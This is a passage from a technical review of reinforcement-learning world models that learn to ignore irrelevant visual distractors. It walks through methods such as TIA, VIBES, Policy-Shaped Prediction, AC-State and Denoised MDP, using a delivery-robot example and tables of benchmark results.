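Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this selection "spatial abstraction" and combines it with dividing long tasks into smaller ones. The resulting system, Skipper, attends to the parts of the environment relevant to each subtask. Zhao also found that planners that generate their own intermediate goals often pursue impossible ones, and added a learned check that rejects such goals.

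### Noticing that the task has changed

A change of task can also change what the robot should attend to. Booker and Majumdar (2022), in *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions*, task a robot dog with following whichever of two people has a treat. They prepare one bisimulation for each case, keeping only the position of the person with the treat. Each bisimulation has its own policy, and the robot has to infer which one to use.

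The robot keeps a probability for each abstraction and updates it at every step. It first allows for the possibility that the treat has changed hands. It then rules out the abstractions that, given what it observes, don't predict the reward it has just received. Finally, it uses the most probable abstraction and that abstraction's policy.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that person 1 has the treat, and that the treat stays with the same person with probability 0.8 at each step. Before the robot sees the next reward, its confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If it is close to person 1 and gets no reward, the first abstraction has made a wrong prediction, so that abstraction's probability drops to 0 and the robot switches to person 2. If the robot is too far from both people to earn a reward, both abstractions predict a reward of 0, so getting no reward leaves its confidence at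 74%.

In 12 trials of about a minute each, a real four-legged robot used the correct abstraction 91% of the time. It took 0.37 seconds on average to detect that the treat had changed hands, and the longest delay averaged 2.31 seconds. The person without the treat could walk in front of the other or leave the camera's view without affecting the policy, since the abstraction in use ignored that person's position.

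The method needs a finite list of possible situations, with an abstraction and a policy for each. It also depends on rewards that reveal a change quickly. The delivery robot's reward comes only at the end of a trip, so if the recipient moved to another desk, the robot would carry the package to the old desk before it had any evidence of the change. Booker and Majumdar suggest that future robots could choose actions partly to find out which situation they are in. These robots would have to weigh the time spent checking against progress on the task.

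## World models trained to predict only what the task needs

The planner that picked out a few grid squares for each prediction worked in a world already divided into squares, but an agent that learns from camera images has only pixels. What its world model keeps from those pixels depends mainly on what the model learns to predict, so researchers have tried several alternatives to predicting whole images.

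### How a Dreamer-style agent learns

Most of this work builds on Dreamer, the family of agents that includes DreamerV3. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, list the four main parts of its world model, which share a latent state sₜ:

- The encoder computes sₜ from the new image oₜ, the previous latent state and the previous action.
- The transition model predicts sₜ from the previous latent state and action, without the image.
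- The reward predictor estimates the reward rₜ from sₜ.
- The decoder reconstructs the image from sₜ.

The latent state is recurrent, so it can carry information about a door that the camera no longer shows. Training maximises the following sum over all recorded time steps:

log q(oₜ | sₜ) + log q(rₜ | sₜ) − β KL( p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the image well, and the second is high when the reward prediction is accurate. The third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the transition model's prediction of the latent state, made without the new image, to the encoder's estimate, which uses it. The divergence is 0 if the image adds nothing to the prediction, and β sets the term's weight.

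The agent then learns its policy from imagined futures. Each one starts from a latent state the agent has actually reached. The policy picks an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. These steps repeat a fixed number of times, for example 15, and a value network then estimates the rewards still to come. A robot can practise thousands of deliveries this way without moving. The imagined futures consist of latent states, so the agent never generates an image while practising. The decoder only helps to train the other parts.

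### Why large backgrounds dominate training

Fu and colleagues score both images and rewards with bell curves of variance 1, so each error adds half its square to the loss. Suppose the delivery robot's camera takes 64-by-64-pixel images, with colour values between 0 and 1, and a television fills 1,600 of the 4,096 pixels. If the decoder gets each of the television's 4,800 colour values wrong by 0.1, the loss rises by 24. If it draws a closed door as open, and the door covers 40 pixels whose values are all wrong by 0.5, the loss rises by 15. Failing to predict the reward for a delivery adds only 0.5. Sharpening the picture of the television therefore lowers the loss of a network with limited capacity more than getting the door right does.

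Fu and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training the original Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Against a plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model could represent everything the task required. With natural video behind the cheetah, all three did much worse, though each increase in size improved performance. Since the task had not changed, the background was probably using capacity that the model needed to represent the cheetah.

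### A second model for the distractors

A model trained to predict only the reward would not need to represent the television, but it could also leave out information the agent needs to choose its actions. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but the agent may need the whole pose to choose its next movement.

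Their method, Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), keeps reconstruction but divides the work between two world models. The task model has a latent state s⁺ and the distractor model a latent state s⁻. The task model maximises

log q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + log q(r | s⁺) − β KL⁺

and the distractor model maximises

log q(o | s⁺, s⁻) + λ₁ log q(o | s⁻) − λ₂ max log q(r | s⁻) − β KL⁻

where KL⁺ and KL⁻ are each model's version of Dreamer's third term. Both models contribute to the first term. Each produces an image, and a learned mask M decides, pixel by pixel, how to blend them:

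reconstruction = M × task image + (1 − M) × distractor image

The λ₂ term is adversarial. A separate predictor is trained to predict the reward from s⁻, and the distractor model is trained to make that impossible. The λ₁ term trains the distractor model to reconstruct as much of the image as it can alone, since otherwise it could satisfy the adversarial term by representing nothing. The policy uses only s⁺.

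In a test where the agent had to move a blue block to a goal, Dreamer's reconstructions sometimes confused the blue block with a yellow distractor. TIA's task model picked out the blue block and the goal, and its advantage over Dreamer grew with the number of distractors. TIA also did better than Dreamer at controlling simulated bodies against video backgrounds, and better than DreamerV2 on six Atari games that the researchers chose because model-based agents did badly on them.

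The method depends on an informative reward. Until the delivery robot completes its first delivery, every reward is 0, so the adversarial term has nothing to remove from s⁻. The distractor model may then capture the whole image, including the robot, while the task model captures nothing. Fu and colleagues observed this kind of failure and expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse. They recommend starting with a large λ₂ and raising λ₁ slowly, but the best settings varied between the simulated bodies. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (*Policy-shaped prediction*, 2024) ran TIA with its default settings on a task in which a one-legged hopper had to stand up, shown on a plain background. TIA averaged 298 over three runs, compared with 867 for DreamerV3. The spread of the scores suggests that one run succeeded and two failed completely.

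TIA also assumes that the distractors do not influence the relevant part of the scene. This assumption fails if a person might step in front of the robot and the task model does not represent them. Fu and colleagues argue that training tends to put strongly interacting objects in the task model and leaves weaker interactions, such as one object briefly hiding another, to the distractor model.

### Matching values instead of images

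Unlike the next reward, values also depend on things that matter only later, such as the door. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a standard for models. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the value update is

T_π v(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

where the average is over the actions π may take and the states s′ that may follow. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if its own update, T̃_π v, is the same for every π in Π and v in V. The corresponding training loss adds up the differences:

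loss = Σ_{π in Π} Σ_{v in V} ‖ T_π v − T̃_π v ‖

Such a model can make any error that leaves these updates unchanged. If no function in V depends on the song, the model can predict the wrong song without affecting them. It can also be wrong about where the robot goes. Suppose a slippery patch of floor sends the robot to one of two places with equal probability, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.5. A model that always predicts a third place, worth 0.7, gives exactly the right update even though the robot never goes there.

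Adding policies and functions rules out more of these wrong models. If a second function gives the three places the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the true average is 0.3 and the model's is 0.9, so the model is ruled out. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left, but this can take many functions. The delivery robot's smaller transition table has 72,000 entries. Each row must add up to 1, so 71,400 of them can vary freely. Ten independent functions, combined with policies that cover all five actions, may still leave as many as 66,000 free. It takes 120 functions, one for each state, to guarantee that no entries are left free.

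This freedom is useful when the model has to be small. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained the usual way, to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. They used three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and restricted how complex the models could be. Policies planned with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially under the tightest restrictions. The researchers also proved that the usual method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one exists within the allowed size.

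MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, is the best-known agent that Grimm and colleagues interpret in this way. It has no decoder. Starting from the latent state of a real observation, its model follows a recorded sequence of actions and learns to predict three things at each step:

loss = Σ over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

The value target combines the rewards that followed with an estimate of later rewards, and the policy target comes from MuZero's search through possible actions. Because MuZero trains on many action sequences and predicts several quantities, it covers more policies and functions than earlier agents of this type. Grimm and colleagues suggest this may explain why it performed better.

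Values can be a poor training signal, though. Fu and colleagues say they may be unstable, because an agent usually learns them from its own earlier estimates. They also depend on rewards. Before the first delivery, a model that predicts 0 everywhere fits the delivery robot's data perfectly, whereas a decoder would already be learning what the corridor looks like. Hutson and colleagues note that MuZero has been very effective in games with a limited set of moves, but that agents that reconstruct images can still do better at controlling simulated bodies. Grimm and colleagues' experiments do not settle the matter, because they gave the model suitable functions in advance instead of having it learn values as it went along.

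### Training the latent state to follow bisimulation

Bisimulation, which groups states with the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group, offers a target between full images and values alone. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match bisimulation distances. For two observations with latent states zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

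( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )²

The first term adds up the differences between the two latent vectors. P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are the predicted distributions over the next latent states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. If two images show the same delivery robot in front of different television programmes, the rewards and predicted futures match, so training pulls the two latent states together. The learned predictions are used only to train the encoder, and a model-free algorithm learns the policy.

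If all rewards are 0, an encoder that maps every image to the same point has a loss of exactly 0, so DBC also needs rewards before it can learn anything. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* points out that DBC measures the distance between predicted futures with ordinary Euclidean distance, whereas a true bisimulation metric uses the metric itself, so the encoder may learn something other than bisimulation. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) still uses the idea, training a world model whose latent distances approximate a bisimulation metric under the agent's own policy. Such a metric can make the model encode noise if the policy responds to that noise.

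The November 2026 paper on variational bisimulation avoids distances altogether. Its method, VIBES, replaces Dreamer's world-model objective with

Σₜ log [ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / p_adv(sₜ | full history) ] + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The numerator is the probability the transition model assigns to the next latent state. The denominator is the probability assigned by a second network, the adversary, which makes the same prediction but has access to all earlier images and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent state must have left out something useful.

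Suppose the delivery robot is in front of a door that is open half the time, and it moves forward. Its latent state records its position but not whether the door is open, so the transition model gives each possible next position a probability of one half. The adversary's input shows whether the door is open, so it gives the correct position a probability of 1, and the first term is log ½, or about −0.69. Adding the door to the latent state raises this term to 0. Omitting the song from the latent state brings no penalty, because neither network then has to predict it.

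The objective doesn't penalise including the song either. The encoder creates the pressure to leave it out. It outputs a vector of length 1 and adds a fixed amount of random noise, which limits how much information the latent state can hold. The paper proves that the best solutions are bisimulations if the latent state can be exactly sufficient for predicting rewards and later latent states. The noise makes exact sufficiency impossible, so the encoder can only come close. The proof also doesn't show that the encoder will drop distractors, so that needs experimental evidence.

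The main experiment used six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, which adds moving backgrounds, changing body colours and camera movement. The agents trained for 500,000 steps and were then tested with new background videos. The table gives the average score over all six tasks and the scores for two of them. CoRe trains its latent state to match predictions made from the past, and HRSSM adds image masking and a bisimulation loss to DreamerV3.

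| Method | All six tasks | Reaching a target | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| VIBES's network with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |

The last row is the most informative comparison because it changes the training objective but keeps the network. The new objective accounts for 284 of the 424 points by which VIBES beats DreamerV3, and the rest comes from other design differences. The adversary adds 95 points on average but almost nothing on the reaching task. The researchers suggest that VIBES does well on reaching because the target affects the reward but not the agent's movements, and methods that focus on the agent's body tend to neglect the target. On walking, VIBES scored lower than both CoRe and its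 own network trained with reconstruction, though the second difference could be due to chance.

A robot-arm benchmark with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds gave a closer result. VIBES averaged 562 for lifting a cube and 757 for turning a tap. A DreamerV3 model with about three times as many parameters scored 607 and 851, but the differences were not statistically significant. A much smaller DreamerV3 model scored 435 and 105. Reconstruction can therefore work well despite a detailed background if the model is large enough, at least when the background stays still during each attempt, as it did here. Without the adversary, VIBES's tap score fell to 365, because two of the six runs never learned the task. The adversary makes up more than half of VIBES's parameters, but the robot needs it only during training.

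VIBES also learned faster than DreamerV3 on a simulated swimmer with 100 segments that received a list of 401 numbers instead of images, so the method isn't specific to images. When there are no rewards, VIBES has the same weakness as DBC, because a constant latent state satisfies its objective. The robot-arm tasks didn't test this, because they gave dense rewards that guided the robot throughout.

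### Distractors that are easy to predict

Some distractors are completely predictable. The delivery robot's shadow moves exactly as the robot does, so a world model can reduce its prediction error by learning every detail of the shadow. Methods that filter out noise, or anything the agent does not affect, would not remove the shadow.

Hutson and colleagues built a benchmark called Reafferent Control around such distractors. Behind a simulated body, they placed one of 2,500 patterns of coloured squares, determined by the time (625 possible values) and the agent's previous action (4 ranges). The table shows scores for making a simulated cheetah run, averaged over three runs of the experiment. DreamerPro replaces reconstruction with a form of matching between images. Denoised MDP sorts information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward. DrQ-v2 is a model-free agent.

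| Method | Plain background | Driving videos | Predictable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 712 | 409 | 383 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 |

DreamerV3 reproduced the background patterns almost perfectly but blurred the cheetah or left it out. This is direct evidence that the model devoted too much of its capacity to the background and too little to the cheetah.

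Policy-Shaped Prediction, Hutson and colleagues' own method, keeps DreamerV3's decoder but gives more weight to the parts of the image that influence the policy. For each pixel it computes how much a small change would alter the agent's action. These numbers are noisy, so an existing image-segmentation network divides the picture into objects and the method averages the numbers within each one. After rescaling the weights to average 1, it mixes them with a uniform weight:

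final weight = 0.9 × policy weight + 0.1

If the door covers 1% of the image and its pixels affect the action 100 times as strongly as the others, this formula raises the door's share of the total weight from 1% under ordinary reconstruction to about 45%. The formula includes a uniform part because an untrained policy responds to pixels more or less at random, and a model weighted only by those responses might never learn enough to improve the policy.

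The method also trains a small network to guess the previous action from the encoded image, and adjusts the encoder to make this harder. The world model receives the action separately, so it does not need to infer the action from a shadow or a coloured pattern.

How much each part contributes is unclear. On the predictable patterns, weighting individual pixels by their effect on the policy, without the other two parts, scored 379, nearly as much as the full method's 383. The action-guessing network without any weighting scored 324, but combining it with pixel weighting, without segmentation, scored only 188. On the plain background, pixel weighting alone scored 418 and the full method scored 712, so the other parts seem to matter most for keeping performance on ordinary images. Each version was run three times, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

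On the harder task, making the hopper stand with the patterns behind it, Policy-Shaped Prediction averaged 128 because one of its three runs succeeded. No other model-based method averaged more than 5. DrQ-v2 did better than every world model on both tasks with these patterns. Its encoder learns together with its policy and value estimates, and no separate objective rewards it for representing the background.

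Hutson and colleagues took the weights from the policy rather than the value because they expected the policy to depend on finer details, such as the distance between a foot and the ground. In the delivery robot's original corridor, however, the value depends on the door but the best action does not, so weights taken from the policy would give the door little more than the uniform part. In the experiments, weights based on the value scored 446 on the patterns, more than any policy-based version of the method, but only 382 on the plain background.

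### Reconstructing only the attended regions

Islam and Huber's TaskSense, from August 2026, removes parts of the image before the encoder receives it. It divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and gives each cell an attention value between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the image by these values, and the decoder has to reconstruct only the result. The full loss is

dynamics loss + reconstruction loss + 0.1 × average attention + action-prediction error

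The third term encourages the model to ignore as much as possible. The fourth keeps it from ignoring everything by requiring the encoder to retain enough information to identify which action the agent took between two images (inverse dynamics).

TaskSense computes its attention from the previous latent state, whereas MaDi uses only the current image. A delivery robot using TaskSense could therefore learn to attend to the door only while it is carrying a package, even if the package is out of view.

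On the six tasks with randomly changing backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. Most of the gain came from the running and walking tasks. Both agents practically failed at hopping, with scores below 2. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, although Islam and Huber write that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 there. When the task was to make the two-legged walker run, TaskSense scored 474 and DreamerV3 scored 724, so filtering evidently removed something useful in that case. Islam and Huber compared TaskSense only with DreamerV3, so these results don't show whether it is better than other methods designed for distractors.

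In tests on two tasks with distracting backgrounds, performance dropped substantially when the action-prediction term was removed or the attention was no longer varied at random during training. Random variation may help because the agent learns to cope with many partial views of the same scene. Making the decoder reconstruct the full image again reduced performance the least, although restricting reconstruction most directly addresses the problem of wasted capacity.

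VIBES trains its policy on imagined latent states without a decoder. This is evidence against Islam and Huber's reason for keeping one, which is that they consider it essential for planning with imagined futures. A better reason is that a decoder provides a training signal when rewards are rare.

TaskSense and Policy-Shaped Prediction also use the agent's actions in opposite ways. TaskSense trains the encoder so that the previous action can be predicted from its output, while Policy-Shaped Prediction trains it so that the action can't be. Islam and Huber's random backgrounds carried no information about the action. In Hutson and colleagues' benchmark, the background depends on the action, so TaskSense's action-prediction term would probably make the encoder attend to the coloured squares. Islam and Huber acknowledge the general problem that features that help to predict actions may not matter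 for reward.

### Describing the task in words

All these methods have to infer what is relevant from rewards or actions. ConfigWM, which Shen and colleagues published in October 2026, receives a short description instead, such as "red ball". The same image can then produce different latent states for different tasks.

Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder receives an image with distractors and a description, and learns to predict the features that a fixed image network computes from a clean version of the same scene. A contrastive loss makes its prediction more similar to the features of the correct clean image than to those of others. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a projection of its output to a compact latent state S, together with a transition model that minimises

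‖ predicted Sₜ₊₁ − actual Sₜ₊₁ ‖² + 0.09 × regularisation

The regularisation term discourages the model from giving every image the same latent state. ConfigWM does not use rewards. To plan, it takes an image of the goal, tries out sequences of actions in its model, and chooses the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal's latent state. It carries out the first part of that sequence, then plans again.

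Shen and colleagues tested ConfigWM on three tasks: moving a ball between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They added as many as eight moving distractors that looked like the target in a different colour. The table shows each model's success rate when trained and tested with the same number of distractors. LeWM learns its encoder and transition model together. DINOv2-WM uses ConfigWM's transition model with a general-purpose image network that receives no description.

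| Task and number of distractors | Random actions | LeWM | DINOv2-WM | ConfigWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, none | 30 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Two rooms, eight | 30 | 41 | 53 | 94 |
| T-shaped block, none | 4 | 81 | 59 | 49 |
| T-shaped block, eight | 4 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Cube, none | 53 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| Cube, eight | 53 | 53 | 53 | 68 |

Adding distractors hurts ConfigWM far less than the other two models. With eight distractors, those two do no better than random actions on the block and cube tasks, even though they trained on such scenes. But ConfigWM is much worse than LeWM at pushing the block when there are no distractors, so its encoder seems to lose detail that precise movements require.

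Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of language by giving ConfigWM the description of a different object in the scene. Its average success rate with distractors fell from 68% to 32%, close to the 29% achieved by random actions, so ConfigWM relies on the description to select the right object. The comparison with DINOv2-WM does not isolate this effect, because ConfigWM's encoder also learned from pairs of cluttered and clean images.

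It also relies on people to decide what a clean image contains. Shen and colleagues generated about 57 million training pairs, in which the clean image kept the named object and the things it interacts with, such as the pusher and the goal for the T-shaped block. If a delivery robot were told to "take the package to the desk", its instructions wouldn't mention the door. Its encoder would learn to keep the door only if the clean training images included it, so a person or an automatic procedure would already have had to recognise that doors matter for deliveries.

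## Modelling what the robot can influence

ConfigWM depends on people to say which objects matter, and most of the other world models depend on rewards. But the delivery robot can see the effects of its actions from the first step, long before it earns a reward. Moving forward changes its view of the corridor but doesn't affect the song on the radio. The robot can therefore start by modelling what its actions affect, before anyone gives it a task.

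### Predicting the action from its effects

An inverse dynamics model receives the states before and after a step and predicts the action taken in between. TaskSense uses this prediction as one term of its loss. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, build a whole world model around it, with no rewards and no decoder. Training minimises

‖ g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖² + λ ‖ h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ ‖²

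Here zₜ is the latent state computed from the image at time t, g predicts the next latent state, h predicts the action, and λ is a weight. The encoder could minimise the first term by giving every image the same latent state, but then h could do no better than guess the average action. The second term therefore trains the encoder to keep information about what the agent did.

Together the two terms keep a randomly moving background out of the latent state. Suppose a dot wanders randomly across the image. Its position doesn't help h, because it has nothing to do with the action, and g can't predict it, so encoding the dot would only increase the loss. Ivashkov and colleagues confirmed this with simple images of two dots. The latent states varied in four main directions when both dots were independently controlled, two for each dot, but in only two when one of the dots moved randomly. The argument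 is weaker for a background that moves predictably, because g can predict it and encoding it adds little to the loss.

Another test used a triangle that moved and turned. When the agent's actions controlled only the triangle's position, a decoder trained afterwards drew a blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The model therefore represented the triangle's rotation only when the agent could control it.

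The method captures less about things the agent moves only indirectly. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, a linear probe (a small predictor trained on the frozen latent state) explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for the same encoder trained with LeWM's objective.

The model can also keep irrelevant things that correlate with the agent's actions, such as a song that was always playing when the robot drove forward in the recordings.

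### Why one step is not enough

Identifying a single action can require very little information. If the delivery robot only moves forward, moves back or waits, and we ignore the door and the ends of the corridor, its latent state could contain just the remainder when its position is divided by three. Along the corridor the remainders run 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, so the change in remainder always shows which action the robot took. The forward model also works perfectly, because the old remainder and the action determine the new one. But positions 2, 5 and 8 all have the same remainder, so the robot can't tell whether it is near the desk.

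Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) identify the general cause in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. If no single state leads to both of two others in one step, a one-step inverse model never has to compare those two as outcomes of the same starting point, so it has no reason to separate them. Positions 5 and 8 are such a pair.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, address this with a method called AC-State. It predicts the first action from two images that are k steps apart, with k chosen at random up to some maximum:

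loss = −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where x is an image and f the encoder. A robot that gets from position 5 to position 8 in three steps must have started by moving forward. A robot that is back at position 5 after three steps could have started with any of the three actions. An encoder that merges positions 5 and 8 can't make both predictions correctly.

This loss doesn't force the encoder to discard anything, since a copy of the whole image would also predict actions well. AC-State therefore restricts the latent state to discrete values and is designed to use the fewest that still give the best predictions.

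The same difference applies to the vase. In the corridor, the chance of breaking it depends on whether the robot is beside it, not on what the robot does there, so the vase doesn't help one-step prediction once the robot's position is known. But if the robot starts one step away from the vase and is in the same place two steps later, and the vase has broken in the meantime, the robot must have moved towards it first. Keeping the vase therefore helps two-step prediction.

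Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and people in the background. AC-State recovered the nine positions perfectly from 14,000 images collected over six hours. A one-step model merged three positions that were far apart. A decoder trained on AC-State's latent states drew the arm correctly and left the television blank.

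The learned states also helped the agent explore. In a maze where a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, random movement reached no more than 25% of the maze. An agent that planned routes to rarely visited latent states covered all of it with the same amount of experience, again without any reward.

### Worlds that split into two parts

Both papers prove guarantees for what Efroni and colleagues call an exogenous block MDP. Its state has an endogenous part s, which the actions can affect, and an exogenous part e, which changes by itself:

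T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × Tₑ(e′ | e)

The agent sees only an observation, such as an image, that depends on both parts. "Block" means that no two states can produce the same observation, so a good enough encoder could always recover s.

The song fits the definition of e, but the door belongs to s because it affects where the robot goes next, even though the robot cannot operate it. Lamb and colleagues explicitly include obstacles that block the agent in s. Encoding the door also helps somewhat with predicting which action the robot took. If a loaded robot stays in front of an open door, it did not try to move forward, but if the door is closed, it may have tried.

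Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, tries sequences of actions and trains a classifier to guess from the final image which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier can't tell two sequences apart, they probably lead to the same endogenous state, so the algorithm drops one of them. It then extends the remaining sequences by one action and repeats. The number of episodes it needs grows as S²A²H, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The formula doesn't include the number of exogenous states, such as the different songs a radio might be playing.

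The guarantees rest on strong assumptions, several of which fail in the corridor.

| Assumption | Path Elimination | AC-State | True of the corridor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parts evolve separately | Yes | Yes | Only if the door counts as endogenous |
| Finitely many endogenous states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Endogenous changes are deterministic | Nearly | Exactly | No, people open the door at random |
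| Every endogenous state is reachable from every other | No | Yes | No, a broken vase stays broken |
| Exploration ignores the exogenous part | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the robot acts at random |

The requirement that the dynamics be nearly deterministic is strict. The probabilities of the next state may differ from those of a deterministic model by at most 1/(4SH) in total, where S is the number of endogenous states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With the vase and the door included, the robot has 240 endogenous states, so the limit for 20-step episodes is about 0.00005. A closed door that opens with probability 0.2 differs by 0.4 from one that always stays closed, which is far above the limit.

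AC-State's guarantee also requires unlimited data and a maximum k large enough to connect any two states. Levine, Stone and Zhang later found that it can fail even then, for example when the endogenous part moves in cycles, and proposed adding a forward model to fix this. The methods may still work in a corridor, but the proofs don't guarantee that they will.

### Controllable or not, relevant or not

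Knowing what a robot can control is not enough to tell which variables affect the task's reward. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers both whether information is controllable and whether it is relevant to the reward. In the paper's example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight, which startles a bird outside. The person cannot control the weather or a distant plane. The table adds the delivery robot's seven variables.

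| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Curtain; position, package, battery | Bird; vase |
| Uncontrollable | Weather; door | Plane; song, wall colour |

Wang, Du and colleagues argue that the agent needs only the top left cell. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is best whatever the weather. This reasoning holds only if the uncontrollable part evolves separately from the controllable part and the total reward is the sum of a separate reward from each.

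A bonus of 0.1 at every step while a certain song plays meets both conditions, because the robot gets the same bonus whatever it does. If a delivery counts only while that song is playing, the second condition fails, and the robot may need to wait for the song. The door fails the first condition because it can stop the robot. The paper gives a similar example, wind, which a sailor can't control but should not ignore. In the paper's formal model, the door has to be grouped with the controllable variables, whichever cell of the table it is in.

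The method learns a world model whose latent state has three parts. The first, x, depends on its own past and the action, and the policy uses only this part. The second, y, changes by itself but may add to the reward. The third, z, may depend on everything but affects only itself. Training minimises

reconstruction and reward errors + α (KLₓ + β KL_y + β KL_z)

The KL terms are the same as in Dreamer, with one for each part. β is at most 1. When it is smaller, as it usually is, the loss penalizes information in x more than in y or z, which encourages the model to keep anything the policy doesn't need out of x. If all three penalties were equal, the model could put the whole scene in x and still fit the data.

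The main experiments omitted z because the full version took longer to train and sometimes performed worse. The simpler model removes uncontrollable things but has no separate place for controllable things that don't matter. It would therefore keep the vase. Keeping the vase in the model is unnecessary for deliveries but may be desirable for other reasons.

One experiment placed a robot in front of a large television and rewarded it for pressing a button that turned the picture green. The model kept the colour and discarded the programme, although both appeared in the same pixels. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) failed to separate the colour from the programme. The table shows scores for controlling simulated bodies, averaged over three tasks and five runs.

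| Background | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 849 | 770 | 801 |
| Video | 228 | 407 | 598 |
| Video and shaking camera | 99 | 152 | 254 |

These distractors had nothing to do with the agent's actions. Denoised MDP did far worse on Hutson and colleagues' background patterns, probably because each action changed the patterns, which made them controllable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises Denoised MDP for the opposite error, arguing that it tends to overlook things the agent can't control even if they influence the reward.

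*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four cells, sorting the output of a frozen image encoder into one group for each. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the two reward-relevant groups have to predict the reward. On tasks without distractors, it scored 14% higher than the world model it started from. The door would still be hard to assign to a group, because it doesn't help predict the next reward once the model's state includes the fact that the robot is at the desk with the package.

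### A latent state in two parts

Several systems use inverse dynamics to separate what an agent can control from what it can't. One is Iso-Dream, a Dreamer-style agent by Pan, Zhu and colleagues, intended for settings such as driving, where other cars move independently. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) applies the idea to a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts latent states instead of reconstructing images.

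CF-JEPA's encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. It reserves 128 for controllable information and 64 for everything else. One network predicts the next controllable part from the current one and the action, and a smaller network predicts the uncontrollable part without the action. The full loss is

forward error + α × action error + adversarial term + 0.09 × regularisation

The action error comes from a network that predicts the action from the controllable part before and after a step. For the adversarial term, a second network predicts the action from the uncontrollable part, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions inaccurate. The regularisation, taken from LeWM, spreads the latent states out. The weight α was 3 or 10, depending on the task. To plan, the agent compares its predictions with a goal image, using only the controllable part of each.

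The distractors were coloured rectangles sliding along the edges of the image, where they did not cover the task. The table shows success rates in percent. The results without distractors for LeWM and the sensorimotor model come from those models' own papers.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | Sensorimotor model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0 | 86 | 66 | 61 |
| | 2 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
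| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0 | 96 | 83 | 78 |
| | 2 | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| | 64 | – | 27 | 57 |
| Moving between two rooms | 0 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| | 2 | 33 | 98 | 95 |
| | 32 | – | 46 | 82 |
| Moving a cube | 0 | 74 | 84 | 81 |
| | 2 | 42 | 84 | 85 |
| | 128 | – | 73 | 70 |

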